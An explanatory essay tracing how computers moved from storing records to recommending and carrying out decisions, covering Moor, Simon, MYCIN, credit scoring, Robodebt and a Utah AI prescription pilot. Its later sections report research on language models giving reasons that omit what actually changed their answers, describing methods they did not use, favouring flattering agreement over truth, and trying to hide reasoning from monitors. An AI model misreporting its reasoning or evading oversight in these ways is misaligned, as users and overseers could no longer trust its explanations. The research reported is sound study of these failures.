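# From storing information to recommending action: computers and the judgements people call uniquely human

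## From keeping records to recommending action

Businesses bought their first computers in the 1950s to keep records and do arithmetic. Within two decades some programs were recommending drug treatments and production schedules, and some systems now carry out what they recommend. The change has fed a long argument about judgement, which here means reaching a conclusion about a particular case that no agreed procedure settles. Judges do this when they sentence an offender, and so do doctors with a puzzling patient, therapists, and anyone facing a hard moral choice. The argument over whether machines may take over such work is partly about what machines can do and partly about who should make the final decision.

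Suppose a woman applies to a bank for a $10,000 loan. The bank's computer stores her application with her income and past repayments, and retrieves the file when a clerk asks for it. A clerk could do the same with a filing cabinet, more slowly. A program then compares her file with those of earlier borrowers, estimates a 12 per cent chance that she will default, and recommends refusing the loan. Finally, it sends her a letter of refusal that nobody at the bank has read.

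A recommendation is an output that names a course of action for a particular case. The word "refuse" is one, but her repayment record and the figure of 12 per cent are not. A lender that charges high interest might accept a risk that a cautious one would turn down. The advice therefore also depends on how much the bank wants to avoid a loss compared with how much it wants her custom, which is not in her file. In practice, somebody at the bank chose a cut-off, perhaps years ago, and the program applies it.

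Sending the letter raises a separate issue, the power to make decisions. In *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, the philosopher James Moor (1979) distinguished this power from the ability to make decisions. He defined ability as being able to select a course of action, and power as having the position and authority to make one's selection count. In his example, many people could make a president's decisions, but only one person at a time has the power to, and that power comes from an election under the Constitution.

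Ability and authority can each exist without the other. A trainee loan officer may judge applications superbly and have no right to approve any of them, while a coin toss can settle a dispute between two people who agree to it, though the coin has no ability at all. Two banks may run the same program and give it different authority. In one, the computer prints "refuse" and a loan officer then makes up her own mind, so the authority is still hers. In the other, the refusal letter goes out unread, so the bank has delegated the authority to the program.

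Moor needed the distinction to answer the objection that computers never decide anything because people use them to decide. He replied that voters also use a president to make decisions, and the president is still a decision maker. The comparison is imperfect, since voters can remove a president and the president can feel the disgrace, but his main point doesn't depend on it. People who delegate the power to decide also delegate control, whatever they think of the recipient. He also held that a computer can do more than land on an option the way the coin does. Arthur Samuel's checkers program looked a few moves ahead, scored the positions it might reach and chose a move on that basis, which Moor counted as deciding in the full sense.

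### Four waves of business computing

Klahr and Leavitt's *Tasks, Organization Structures, and Computer Programs*, a chapter of the 1967 volume *The Impact of Computers on Management*, gives the best early account of how companies moved along these stages. Writing as the change was happening, they described four waves.

Managers first used computers to process records. They bought them as brute-force arithmetic devices, expecting them to do known work faster and more cheaply than people did. Typically this work was payroll. A large manufacturer already had a payroll office where clerks carried out prescribed steps in a set order under a supervisor, so the office worked much like a program. The computer took over the clerks' arithmetic and filing and much of the supervisor's coordinating, but no real decisions. Gorry and Morton (1971), in *A Framework for Management Information Systems*, classed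 payroll and simple status reports as information handling rather than decision making, and noted that such work took up a large share of computer time in many organisations.

Recommendation entered business computing with operations research, the use of mathematical models to find the best course of action. Klahr and Leavitt dated its arrival in industrial computing to about 1955. It affected the groups that controlled stock and scheduled production, programming tasks that people had done by judgement or not at all. Stock reordering is the clearest example. Gorry and Morton recalled that a well-paid middle manager once decided when to reorder a part and how many to buy, and that his skill could make a real difference to profits. By 1971 a formula did this better than most people could, on average and for standard items.

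The formula, known as the economic order quantity, is short enough to give in full:

Q = √(2DK / h)

Here D is the number of parts the firm uses in a year, K the fixed cost of placing one order, h the cost of keeping one part in stock for a year, and Q the best number to order at a time. Larger orders reduce ordering costs but raise storage costs, and the total is lowest when the two are equal. A firm that uses 1,200 parts a year, pays $50 per order and spends $3 a year to store each part should order 200 at a time, which costs it $300 a year in ordering and $300 in storage. "Order 200 now" is a recommendation because it names a course of action for a particular case, even though the calculation is simple. It doesn't require a computer either; the engineer Ford Harris published the formula in 1913. Computers made it easy to apply the formula to thousands of parts and to recalculate whenever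 demand changed.

Information systems combined programs with communications equipment to gather data from across a company in one place. In some cases, decisions moved with the data from one department to another. The Westinghouse Telecomputer Center, running by the mid-1960s, was an advanced example. More than 100 sales offices could send it orders by teletype. Its programs found the goods at the warehouse nearest the customer, sent that warehouse shipping instructions, calculated prices and tax, printed the invoice and updated the stock record. If stock had fallen to the reorder point, formulas set the size of the replacement order. On average, the shipping instructions started less than three seconds after a complete order arrived. Klahr and Leavitt called the order-processing programs a nonhuman replacement for several classes of clerks, inventory controllers and supervisors.

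About sixty years ago, Westinghouse's computer was already choosing a warehouse and instructing it to ship, which is equivalent to sending the letter in the loan example. This doesn't fit the usual story, in which computers first stored information, then advised, and only recently began to act. Few people objected to the computer placing these orders, presumably because the rules for filling an order were settled and a mistake meant a late delivery of some industrial part.

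Klahr and Leavitt's remaining wave, heuristic programs, had hardly reached industry when they wrote. These programs use rules of thumb on problems with far too many possible solutions to check, as in chess, and narrow the options by good but fallible guesses. A few were just appearing in production scheduling and in planning where to put warehouses, but they had replaced almost nobody. Klahr and Leavitt thought that the programs' single-mindedness in particular would have to go before they replaced managers. The programs did not work on one problem while solving another, and they did not detect anything they had not been told to look for. A scheduling program might meet every stated requirement of a machine shop and still miss the "irrational" things that a good foreman attends to. Klahr and Leavitt did not claim to know whether those things affected the work, and so whether missing them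 would do any harm.

### Programmed and non-programmed decisions

Computers took over stock control early, but not the work of the executive committee. The standard explanation uses a distinction drawn by Herbert Simon, a theorist of organisations who by 1958 was also claiming, with Allen Newell, that machines could think. In *The New Science of Management Decision* (1960), which Gorry and Morton quote at length, Simon called decisions programmed to the extent that they are repetitive and routine, and that people have worked out a definite procedure for them. He called them non-programmed to the extent that they are "novel, unstructured and consequential", so that whoever faces them must rely on general intelligence. He meant the two as the ends of a continuum, and every firm has decisions at many points along it.

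Simon also split decision-making into phases. One must first find out that something calls for a decision (he called this intelligence, in the military sense), then devise possible courses of action, then choose among them. Gorry and Morton, who preferred the words "structured" and "unstructured", used the phases to test what a computer could take over. In simple stock control, a rule covers all three. The reorder point reveals the problem, the formula generates a solution, and the choice follows automatically. The loan application is nearly as structured. The applicant brings the problem to the bank, which has only a few possible answers and uses a cut-off to choose one. But when a bank considers going into mortgages, nobody has brought it a problem, the options are open-ended, and its directors may disagree for years about whether the decision was a good one. Klahr and Leavitt found the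 same two difficulties at the top of every large company, where it is often unclear what the problem is and equally unclear when someone has solved it.

On this account, the boundary depends on what people currently understand, so it moves as their understanding changes. Gorry and Morton expected decisions to cross it steadily. Stock reordering was the model case. Once analysts understood the decision well enough to write it down, the system could handle it. They did not think managers would run out of work, because ten more problems were waiting for every one solved.

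This optimistic picture overlooks part of Simon's definition. He wrote that a decision might have no set procedure because it is new, because its structure is elusive or complex, or because it is so important that it deserves "a custom-tailored ...". Better analysis can make a decision less novel or obscure, but not less important. A busy criminal court passes similar sentences every week, yet many people would still want the judge to consider each defendant afresh. If they are right, some decisions stay non-programmed because people choose to keep them that way, and a better program would not by itself be a reason to change them.

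### A forecast for the 1980s

In 1958 Leavitt and Thomas Whisler had published "Management in the 1980's" in the *Harvard Business Review*, one of the first attempts to predict how computers would affect the people who run companies. They expected companies to have far fewer middle managers and control to move towards the top. In *Computerized Management Information Systems and Organizational Structures*, Zannetos and Sertel (1970) list them first among the writers who thought computers would centralise organisations.

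Pinsonneault and Kraemer (1993), in *The Impact of Information Technology on Middle Managers*, set out the reasoning behind such forecasts, drawing on several authors who made similar predictions. In this account, middle managers mostly carry information up to the top of a firm and instructions back down. A computer can do both, so senior people no longer need the intermediaries. A few of the displaced managers move up to more creative work at the top, most move down to routine supervision, and the organisation ends up shaped like an hourglass.

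Five years after the forecast, Leavitt was still confident that computers would reach managers, though he now described an effect on how they think. In *The Manager of Tomorrow*, Leavitt (1963) argued that earlier technology had changed products and factory work while executives carried on much as before. Computers, however, could be used for decision making in almost any field, from warehousing to promotions, and so could serve as "a major adjunct" to the manager's own brain. He argued that once the tools exist for solving a problem systematically, nobody has a reasonable excuse for solving it by intuition. He also expected managers to find out sooner whether they had been right. In marketing and advertising, he observed, nobody could usually tell whether a decision had been good, and this had protected the people making the decisions.

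Looking back over their four waves in 1966, Klahr and Leavitt reported that computers had changed many routine jobs at lower levels but had hardly affected the jobs of top managers. The effects in the middle were unclear, but "certainly middle line managers have not been swept away". Companies were centralising information faster than decisions. Some firms used a central store of data to make decisions centrally, while in others people at every level used it and made as many decisions as before, or more. Klahr and Leavitt attributed the limited effects to a plateau, since nearly all the computers in use were still doing record processing or operations research. They added, "defensively on the part of one author", that it was not yet 1986.

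The 1980s did not settle the matter. Pinsonneault and Kraemer found four studies that directly linked computers to fewer middle managers and four that linked them to more. Whisler himself conducted interviews in 19 insurance companies and found that computers had reduced the number of management levels. At a shoe manufacturer, however, the clerical workforce fell by 17 per cent after new systems came in, while the managerial workforce grew by more than 22 per cent. In 1997, *Middle Management Downsizing* still described thirty years of research findings as inconsistent.

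Pinsonneault and Kraemer's explanation was that the outcome depends on who controls the computers and the firm's main decisions. Where top managers controlled both, they tended to use computers to reduce the number of middle managers. Where control was spread more widely, middle managers used the same technology to add to their own numbers. The evidence for this is suggestive at best. Pinsonneault and Kraemer fitted the explanation to existing studies, only one of the studies that reported a decline had defined "middle manager", and a single case study gave preliminary support. If the explanation is roughly right, though, Leavitt and Whisler's mistake was to infer a change in authority from a change in ability. They could see what a computer would enable a company president to do, but what he would then do about his subordinates depended on how power was distributed in the firm.

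### Helping the manager decide

By about 1970 the people who built these systems faced two problems, which Jarvis described in *Decision Support Systems*, a review of the field for the US Army in the late 1970s. First, where a computer could not make a decision, companies had used it to print information for whoever could, and it printed more than anyone could absorb. Decision makers received boxes of printout although everyone knew that they would look at only a few numbers. Second, breakthroughs in handing decisions over to computers were becoming less frequent. Jarvis judged that computers had "about reached" saturation in replacing human decision makers, while many kinds of decision remained virtually untouched.

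Designers responded by no longer trying to replace the decision-maker. They turned to decision support systems, programs that supply data, models or advice to a person, who then makes the decision. The idea took shape in the late 1960s, when cheap remote terminals first made it practical for a manager to ask a computer a question, look at the answer and ask another. The systems were best suited to what their designers called semi-structured decisions, where a procedure covers only part of the work. For example, a planner might have the program calculate the cost of each possible production schedule, then decide for herself which customer could wait.

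The founders did not quite agree about what managers lacked. Gorry and Morton thought that most managers already had plenty of information but needed better ways of making sense of it, because their mental models were crude. Many predicted the future by extrapolating from the past. Gorry and Morton expected that giving managers more data, even if it was faster and more accurate, would overwhelm them. The designers Jarvis surveyed cared most about the link between person and machine, and put their effort into colour graphics, light pens and commands that resembled English. Some of them doubted that managers would ever trust a sophisticated model they did not understand. Jarvis thought this only partly true, since people come to trust something they have seen work many times even if they don't understand it, as most drivers trust a car.

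Decision support systems range from those that only report information to those that recommend an action. One of Jarvis's examples is a message that machine utilisation has passed 75 per cent for the period, which leaves the reader to work out what to do. Simulations go further and show what would probably happen under each course of action, and optimisation methods identify the best course. All of these count as decision support as long as a person makes the final choice, however much of the reasoning the machine has done, and even if that person is a manager who approves whatever the optimiser proposes.

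The whole field rested on the premise that a person and a computer together would make better decisions than either could alone. Jarvis described this as the idea whose time had come. It was a hope backed by good engineering, but psychologists and doctors took a long time to start testing it properly.

### From recommending to acting

The talk of saturation was premature, because programs were by then beginning to handle problems that no formula covered. Expert systems, which draw conclusions from if-then rules obtained from specialists, arrived in the 1970s; one of them, MYCIN, advised doctors on antibiotics. Lenders came to rely on programs that scored credit applicants, much as the bank's program rated the woman who wanted $10,000. From the 1990s, online shops and film services made recommendations to millions of people a day, but the stakes were so low that hardly anyone thought of them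 as advice. These earlier programs were each restricted to a single subject, whereas the same language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text, can comment on a loan, a rash or a quarrel with a sister, and give reasons if asked. Agents, which are now usually language models equipped to carry out a series of actions towards a goal, can also act on such problems.

These practices overlap more than they replace one another. In the 1920s, sociologists were already scoring prisoners' prospects on parole by adding up points, without computers. Most large organisations today run a payroll program, a stock formula, a scoring model and a chatbot side by side.

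Acting on a recommendation is not new either, as the Westinghouse warehouses show, but the sort of decision has changed. In January 2026 the state of Utah announced a pilot in which a system from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. In *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce called it the first state-approved programme in the country to let an AI system take part legally in medical decisions about renewals. According to Fortune (2026), the system checks the patient's prescription history, takes the patient through a set of clinical questions and sends approved renewals directly to a pharmacy. Much as with the loan, the program retrieves a file, reaches a recommendation and carries it out.

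The limits are fairly tight. The pilot covers 192 drugs for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* explains that the system can only renew what a licensed provider has already prescribed, for 30, 60 or 90 days at a time. The terms of the pilot also have physicians review the system's output for the first 250 patients, so Fortune's report that no doctor was required was premature.

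Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that, over the first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations. In between six and seven of every hundred cases, then, the system would have renewed a drug and the physician disagreed. This figure is hard to interpret because a disagreement is not necessarily an error by the system, let alone an injury to a patient, and two doctors would not always agree either. The sample was also small, and the reviewing physicians were Doctronic's own, though the state's AI office has started an independent review.

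The figures measure only the system's ability. Its authority came from an agreement between the company and the Department of Commerce. The physicians and other clinicians in charge of medical licensing in Utah would normally have a say in who may prescribe, but they told reporters that the pilot had blindsided them (Medical Economics, *Can AI safely renew your patients' prescriptions?*, 2026).

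## How a program turns stored information into a recommendation

Programs have turned stored facts into recommendations mainly by applying rules obtained from specialists, adding up a score, or generating text with a language model. Like the bank's cut-off, all three methods depend on a judgement about which mistakes are worse. In a scoring system that judgement can be a single visible number, but in a language model it is very hard to find.

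### Rules obtained from specialists

MYCIN, an expert system that Stanford researchers began building in 1972, advised doctors on antibiotics for blood infections and meningitis. Doctors often have to start treating these infections before a laboratory identifies the organism. Waiting can kill the patient, but covering every possibility means giving several drugs, each with its own side effects.

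*Annotated Typescript of a Sample MYCIN Consultation* reproduces a session about a real patient, a 34-year-old man with signs of meningitis, though his doctors had not used the program to treat him. MYCIN asked the user 43 numbered questions, and the user could answer "unknown" or attach a degree of certainty from 1 to 10. To determine which questions to ask, the program started from the goal of recommending a treatment, found the rules relevant to that goal and checked their conditions one by one. It asked the user when it could not establish a condition from earlier answers or other rules.

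One of these rules, number 545, applies to bacterial meningitis when no organisms are visible on the stained sample. If the patient is more than ten days old, caught the infection in hospital and has not had neurosurgery, these facts count as evidence for several organisms, including *E. coli* (0.75) and *Klebsiella pneumoniae* (0.5).

The numbers are certainty factors, which run from −1 to 1 and represent how far the evidence should lower or raise belief in a conclusion, so 0.75 does not mean a 75 per cent chance of *E. coli*. If a rule's conditions were uncertain, MYCIN multiplied the rule's factor by that of the least certain condition. In the session, rule 545 supported *E. coli* at 0.74 instead of 0.75, probably because the factor for a bacterial infection was 0.98.

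When two rules supported the same conclusion, MYCIN combined them with this formula:

CF = CF1 + CF2 × (1 − CF1)

Suppose one rule supports *E. coli* with a certainty of 0.6 and another with 0.5. The first rule leaves a gap of 0.4 to complete certainty, which is 1. The second closes half of that gap, which gives 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8. Applying the rules in the opposite order gives the same result.

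In the session, MYCIN identified four organisms worth covering. It then asked about allergies, kidney function and weight, and searched for a treatment that would cover all four with few drugs and low toxicity. It recommended ampicillin and gentamicin, with doses calculated for a 70-kilogram man. When the user asked for an alternative without ampicillin, the program proposed gentamicin with penicillin.

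The patient had also been seriously burned, which another rule counted as evidence for *Pseudomonas* with a factor of 0.5. Other organisms can infect burned patients too, but *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, a chapter in the 1984 retrospective on MYCIN by its builders, says *Pseudomonas* received extra weight because it often causes fatal infections and resists most common antibiotics. The 0.5 therefore combined an estimate of how likely the organism was with a judgement of how bad it would be to miss it. The chapter acknowledges the criticism that such judgements were "buried" in the certainty factors. A doctor who thought the danger was overstated could not correct for that without also making the evidence look weaker.

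MYCIN justified its advice by displaying its rules. When it asked whether a patient had caught his infection in hospital, the user typed WHY, and the program printed rule 545, showing which conditions it had already established and which one it had not. The user then typed HOW to find out how it had concluded that the infection was bacterial, and the program listed seven rules. Typing WHY twice showed the larger goal behind a question. Scott, Clancey and colleagues (1977), in *Explanation Capabilities of Production-Based Consultation Systems*, argued that both experts and non-experts would be more likely to accept a program that could explain its advice.

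These explanations accurately showed the rules that had produced the conclusion. They could not show that a rule was medically sound, although some rules came with a justification and a reference. For example, one rule about fungal meningitis included the patient's race among its conditions. A doctor who doubted the rule could print it, read the stated reason and look up the 1976 journal article it cited.

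### Where the rules break down

Rules are convenient because an expert can add one without rereading the others, and MYCIN eventually had about 500. But pieces of uncertain evidence can't always be treated separately. In an example from *The Certainty-Factor Model* (Heckerman, 2016), radio, television and newspapers all report that thousands of people have died after the Chernobyl disaster. If each report has a certainty factor of 0.5, the formula combines the three into 0.875. If all three outlets relied on the same telephone interview, however, there is only one piece of evidence, and the factor should have stayed at 0.5.

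How a belief arose can also matter. A ringing burglar alarm is evidence of a burglary, and an earthquake can set off an alarm. A program that chains these two rules will treat news of an earthquake as evidence of a burglary. But if the alarm is ringing, an earthquake makes a burglary less likely because it explains the noise. Heckerman pointed out that adding a rule that earthquakes count against burglaries doesn't solve the problem, because an earthquake should make no difference if nobody has reported an alarm.

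MYCIN's builders had noticed several weaknesses themselves. Many weak pieces of evidence could add up to near-certainty; for example, ten rules with a factor of only 0.2 combine to 0.89. The original method of handling contrary evidence was worse. Eight or nine supporting rules might bring a conclusion to 0.999, and then a single opposing rule at 0.8 would reduce it to 0.199, just under the cutoff below which MYCIN ignored a condition. From about 1977, a revised formula left the figure at 0.99. The builders left most of the other faults alone because the program still gave good advice, partly because it only had to identify a group of organisms to treat rather than the single most likely one.

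### How good the advice was

Moor's figure for MYCIN came from a preliminary evaluation in which experts accepted its treatment recommendations in 75 per cent of cases. This was probably the first of three studies described in *The Problem of Evaluation*, another chapter of the builders' book. In that study, five Stanford specialists in infectious disease reviewed MYCIN's advice on 15 cases and approved of just under 75 per cent of it. They knew they were assessing a computer, and there were signs that this made them stricter. No one knew how often they would have approved of a colleague's advice.

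The second study used ten reviewers, half of them from outside Stanford. The builders had improved the rules considerably by then, but the result was again about 75 per cent. They began to suspect that specialists disagreed with one another too much for anyone to score much higher.

The third study, *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979), used ten difficult cases of meningitis from a county hospital's records. Each case had ten prescriptions: MYCIN's, the treatment the patient had actually received, and one each from five Stanford faculty specialists, a research fellow in infectious diseases, a resident and a medical student. Eight specialists from other institutions rated all the prescriptions without knowing who had written them or that a computer was involved.

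| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable", out of 80 | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MYCIN | 52 | 65% |
| Best-rated faculty specialist | 50 | 62.5% |
| Average of the five faculty specialists | 44.4 | 55.5% |
| Treatment actually given | 46 | 57.5% |
| Medical student | 24 | 30% |

MYCIN came first, but it beat the best faculty specialist by only two ratings out of 80. The differences among the ten prescribers were statistically significant overall, though the student's low score must account for some of that. The results suggest that MYCIN performed about as well as good specialists on this task. Its prescriptions would have covered every treatable organism the laboratory later identified, but so would those of three faculty specialists and the treatment actually given by the hospital's doctors. Those doctors, however, had prescribed heavily. They gave two or three drugs in eight of the ten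 cases, and in six of those eight a single drug or none would have been enough.

Yu and colleagues acknowledged that ten cases is a small sample. The study also left out part of a doctor's work, because somebody had already examined the patients, ordered the tests and written up the findings. The human prescribers worked from the same summaries, so the comparison was fair to them, but it did not test whether a doctor at the bedside would have noticed the right things and entered them correctly.

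Even so, hospitals never used MYCIN in routine care. The builders' account, *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, attributes this mainly to practical problems. A consultation could take 30 minutes to an hour when the shared research computer was busy. The doctor had to find a terminal and type in laboratory results that other Stanford computers already held. Most doctors also seemed satisfied with how they already chose antibiotics, so the builders doubted that doctors would go to this trouble. Two of the project's medical experts were leaving, money for expanding the rules was hard to find, and the researchers wanted to move on to a better design.

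Active work on MYCIN stopped in late 1978. Within five years its rules were badly out of date because a new generation of antibiotics had arrived. The same group's next program, ONCOCIN, advised on chemotherapy and went into limited use at a Stanford clinic in 1981. It took only five to seven minutes of a doctor's time and replaced a form that doctors had filled in by hand.

### Scores and the cost of mistakes

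A scoring system replaces the specialist's rules with points. An analyst usually sets the points by fitting them to past cases, so that the predicted risks match what actually happened. Here is an invented scorecard for a bank, filled in for one applicant:

| Fact in the file | Points if yes | Points if no | This applicant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Missed a payment in the past two years | −10 | +15 | Yes: −10 |
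| Same employer for at least two years | +16 | 0 | Yes: +16 |
| Debt payments below a third of income | +18 | −5 | Yes: +18 |
| Total | | | 24 |

On this scorecard a total of 0 means that default and repayment are equally likely, and every additional 20 points doubles the odds of repayment. If S is the total, the probability of default is:

p = 1 / (1 + 2^(S/20))

For 24 points this comes to about 0.3. If the applicant had not missed a payment, he would have had 49 points and a default risk of about 15 per cent.

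To get a recommendation from this figure, the bank has to compare the two mistakes it could make. Call refusal the action. Let B be the benefit of acting when action is needed, which here is the loss that the bank avoids by refusing someone who would have defaulted. Let C be the harm of acting when it is not needed, the profit that the bank gives up by refusing someone who would have repaid. Refusing is worth it on average if p × B is greater than (1 − p) × C. Rearranging this gives the action threshold:

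act if p > C / (B + C)

Suppose a default would cost the bank $4,000 and a repaid loan would earn it $1,000. The ratio of C to B is then 1:4, and the threshold is 1/5, or 0.2. The applicant's risk of 0.3 is above the threshold, so the program recommends refusing the loan. On average, refusing applicants like him saves the bank $1,200 each in losses and costs it $700 each in profit. A second lender would also lose $4,000 on a default, but it charges so much interest that a repaid loan would earn it $4,000. Its ratio is 1:1 and its threshold is 0.5, so the same applicant gets his loan. The lenders have the same file and the same prediction, and their decisions differ only because a repaid loan is worth more to the second lender.

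One can also work backwards from a decision to the values it implies. The program described earlier refused a woman with a 12 per cent chance of default, which makes sense only if her bank valued avoiding a default at more than seven times the profit on a good loan. Perhaps it did, or perhaps the cut-off dated from a time when lending was less profitable. The calculation leaves out the woman's own loss from being refused, because B and C cover only the bank's gains and losses. If the bank had to count her loss as part of C, the threshold would rise and the program would refuse fewer people.

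Unlike a certainty factor, the threshold keeps likelihood and value separate, so a manager who disagrees with the valuation can change it without changing the prediction. The prediction can still be wrong, for example if a recession makes the old points too generous. The bank also learns about repayment only from the people it lent to, so its records contain little evidence about the kind of applicant it has always turned down.

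### Correct records and false debts

A program can also go wrong before it reaches any threshold, by drawing a conclusion that a correct record does not support. Australia's Robodebt scheme did this on a large scale. From 2015 to 2019, the government used it to look for people who had been overpaid welfare. Welfare payments depended on a person's income each fortnight, but the tax office's records gave income for longer periods, often a year. When those records disagreed with the income a person had reported, and the person did not supply payslips or other proof, the scheme spread the tax office's figure evenly across the fortnights.

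Suppose someone earns $2,000 in each of 13 fortnights and nothing in the other 13. Her income for the year is $26,000, which averages to $1,000 a fortnight. To keep the sums simple, suppose also that the benefit is $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $200. She correctly claimed $500 in each of the 13 fortnights when she had no work. If she is assumed to have earned $1,000 in each of those fortnights, her entitlement comes to only $100. The calculation therefore produces an overpayment of $400 a fortnight and a total debt of $5,200, when she owes nothing.

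The annual total and the division by 26 were both correct. The error was treating the average as evidence of what she earned in any particular fortnight, which works only if her income was steady. People who claim benefits for part of a year often do so because their income is not steady, so the method was least reliable for many of the people it was used on. Asking them to disprove the result made this worse, since some had to find payslips from jobs they had left years before.

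In 2021 Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court approved a settlement for the people affected. He said the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people. A royal commission reported in 2023 that the scheme had been "neither fair nor legal". Anyone who saw the formula could have found the fault by testing it on a casual worker's payslips.

### Advice from a language model

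A language model has no comparable formula for its advice. Its developer first trains it to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a huge quantity of text, repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers to make the correct continuation more likely. The text includes medical textbooks, lending manuals and a great deal of advice that people have posted online. A model that continues such text well can produce something that resembles advice on almost any subject.

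At this stage the language model may answer a question with another question, as people do online. Developers therefore train it further on examples of good answers and on human ratings. In the standard method, people choose the better of two answers to the same request. Developers train a second model to predict these choices, then adjust the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Many now also use ratings from other models, along with automatic checks in subjects such as mathematics and programming.

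A user gives the finished model a question and any accompanying documents. The model computes probabilities for possible next pieces of text, selects a piece, adds it to what it has written so far, and repeats. It generates both the recommendation and the reasons for it this way. People generally like advice that comes with reasons, so training on their ratings makes the model more likely to include reasons.

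The method can produce fluent statements that are false, including references to cases or articles that do not exist. The ratings can also favour inaccurate answers. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) that human raters, and models trained on such ratings, sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with the user to a correct one.

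Suppose a loan officer describes the applicant with the 30 per cent risk to a language model and it recommends refusing him. That advice implies some valuation, because 30 per cent is too high for one lender and acceptable to another, but the model contains no B or C that she could look up. The valuation depends on the text the model learned from, the raters' choices, the developer's written guidelines and the wording of her question. She could estimate it by describing hundreds of applicants with different risks and noting where the advice switches from lending to refusing. But the switching point might move if she phrased the question differently, and it would reveal little about how the same model weighs a missed infection against an unnecessary drug. Stating the bank's costs in the question would be more practical, though she would still have to check that the advice followed from them.

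### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

A language model produces its reasons in the same way as its advice, so the reasons may not describe how it arrived at the advice. Yanda Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They took models that write out their reasoning before answering and gave them multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the options. When a model switched to the suggested answer, evidently because of the hint, the researchers checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39 per cent.

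Both models date from early 2025, so the percentages may not hold for current ones. The experiment measured omissions, and a model that leaves out a hint can still give reasons that influenced its answer. The experiment does show that reasoning can look complete while omitting something that changed the answer.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), another Anthropic team, led by Jack Lindsey, traced the internal steps Claude 3.5 Haiku used to add 36 and 59. One set of steps estimated the total while another worked out the last digit, and together they gave 95. When asked how it had got the answer, the model described the school method of adding the units and carrying the one, which is correct but wasn't the method it had used.

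A model's written reasoning seems to be more informative when the model needs it to reach an answer. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued this in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025). When a task was hard enough to require written intermediate steps, the models they tested struggled to do the work while hiding it from a system that read those steps. This is encouraging for long calculations, but less so for advice about a loan or a quarrel, where a model can often answer without any working and the reasons it writes may have little to do with how it reached the answer.

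The loan officer can still assess the reasons as an argument. If the reason given for refusal is that the applicant missed a payment last March, she can check whether he did and decide how much it matters. But she cannot assume that the model would have recommended lending if he had paid on time. She could work that out for the scorecard from its table, which puts his risk at 15 per cent without the missed payment, but to test the language model she would have to change that one fact and ask again, preferably several times.

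## The view that machine judgement is a question of measured competence

One view of machine judgement holds that only tests can establish what a machine judges well, and that nobody can rule out any kind of judgement beforehand. A loan officer runs a small test of this kind by changing one fact and asking a language model again. Moor gave a careful version of the view in 1979. Two decades earlier, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell had made much stronger claims, which Moor thought went beyond what they knew.

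### Simon and Newell's forecast

*Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958) is the text of a talk that Simon gave in Pittsburgh in November 1957, at the banquet of a society whose members built formulas for stock control and production scheduling. He told them their methods had done much more for the factory manager than for the board of directors.

*1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (Conversable Economist, 2020) reprints passages in which Simon and Newell call a problem well structured if someone can state it in numbers and solve it by a known, practicable calculation. Most of an executive's important problems fail this test in one of three ways. The answer may be words rather than numbers, as in a sick-leave policy. The goal may be vague, as in assessing a school system. And for most practical problems, nobody knows a procedure for calculating the answer.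 Experienced managers therefore handled these problems by "judgment and intuition".

Simon and Newell announced that computers would soon take on problems that call for judgement, using programs that search by rules of thumb. "Intuition, insight, and learning are no longer exclusive possessions of humans," they wrote, and they expected that within "a visible future" machines would handle the whole range of problems that people do. Their best evidence was the Logic Theorist, a program they had written with Cliff Shaw, which proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*. They also mentioned a program that designed small electric motors to customers' specifications and a computer at the University of Illinois that composed music. Simon warned his audience that there were still very few successful examples.

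Most of the programs also worked toward exact goals. No procedure is guaranteed to find a proof, but anyone trained in logic can check one. Roughly the same is true of designing a motor. The programs therefore showed progress on problems where nobody knew a procedure, but hardly any on problems with vague goals, and vague goals are a large part of what makes management difficult. The music was an exception, and the evidence for its quality was that "a competent judge" had told Simon it was interesting.

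Simon (1973) later argued that no real boundary separates well-structured problems from ill-structured ones, and that machines would need no new kind of process to solve the latter. For example, whoever writes the sick-leave policy might break it into smaller questions, such as how many days to allow and when to ask for a doctor's note, and a program could estimate what each answer would cost. But someone still has to decide how much the firm should spend so that sick employees can stay home.

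The speech also made four predictions for the next ten years, including that a computer would be world chess champion. Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, thirty years after the deadline. Critics responded before the ten years were up. The psychologists Gigerenzer and Goldstein recount that the speech drew heavy criticism from psychologists and mathematicians. One of them, Richard Bellman, objected to the claim that machines think, learn and create. Simon and Newell replied that they meant these words in the same sense people use when talking about humans.

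### Moor's empirical position

Moor began by distinguishing two senses of deciding. The narrow sense is just selecting, as when someone picks a card for a magician, while the broad sense includes first finding and weighing the possible actions. Moor's example of the broad sense was Samuel's checkers program. Samuel estimated that exploring every line of play would take 10²¹ centuries even on an extremely fast machine, so the program used a formula that gave some features of the board more weight than others. It adjusted the weights and improved by playing many games, some against itself. A person could choose her moves with the same formula, only more slowly, and she would still be deciding.

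Moor didn't think that deciding has to be conscious either. Drivers in heavy traffic make complicated decisions while thinking about something else. If people can decide without being aware of it, a computer's lack of awareness doesn't mean it can't decide.

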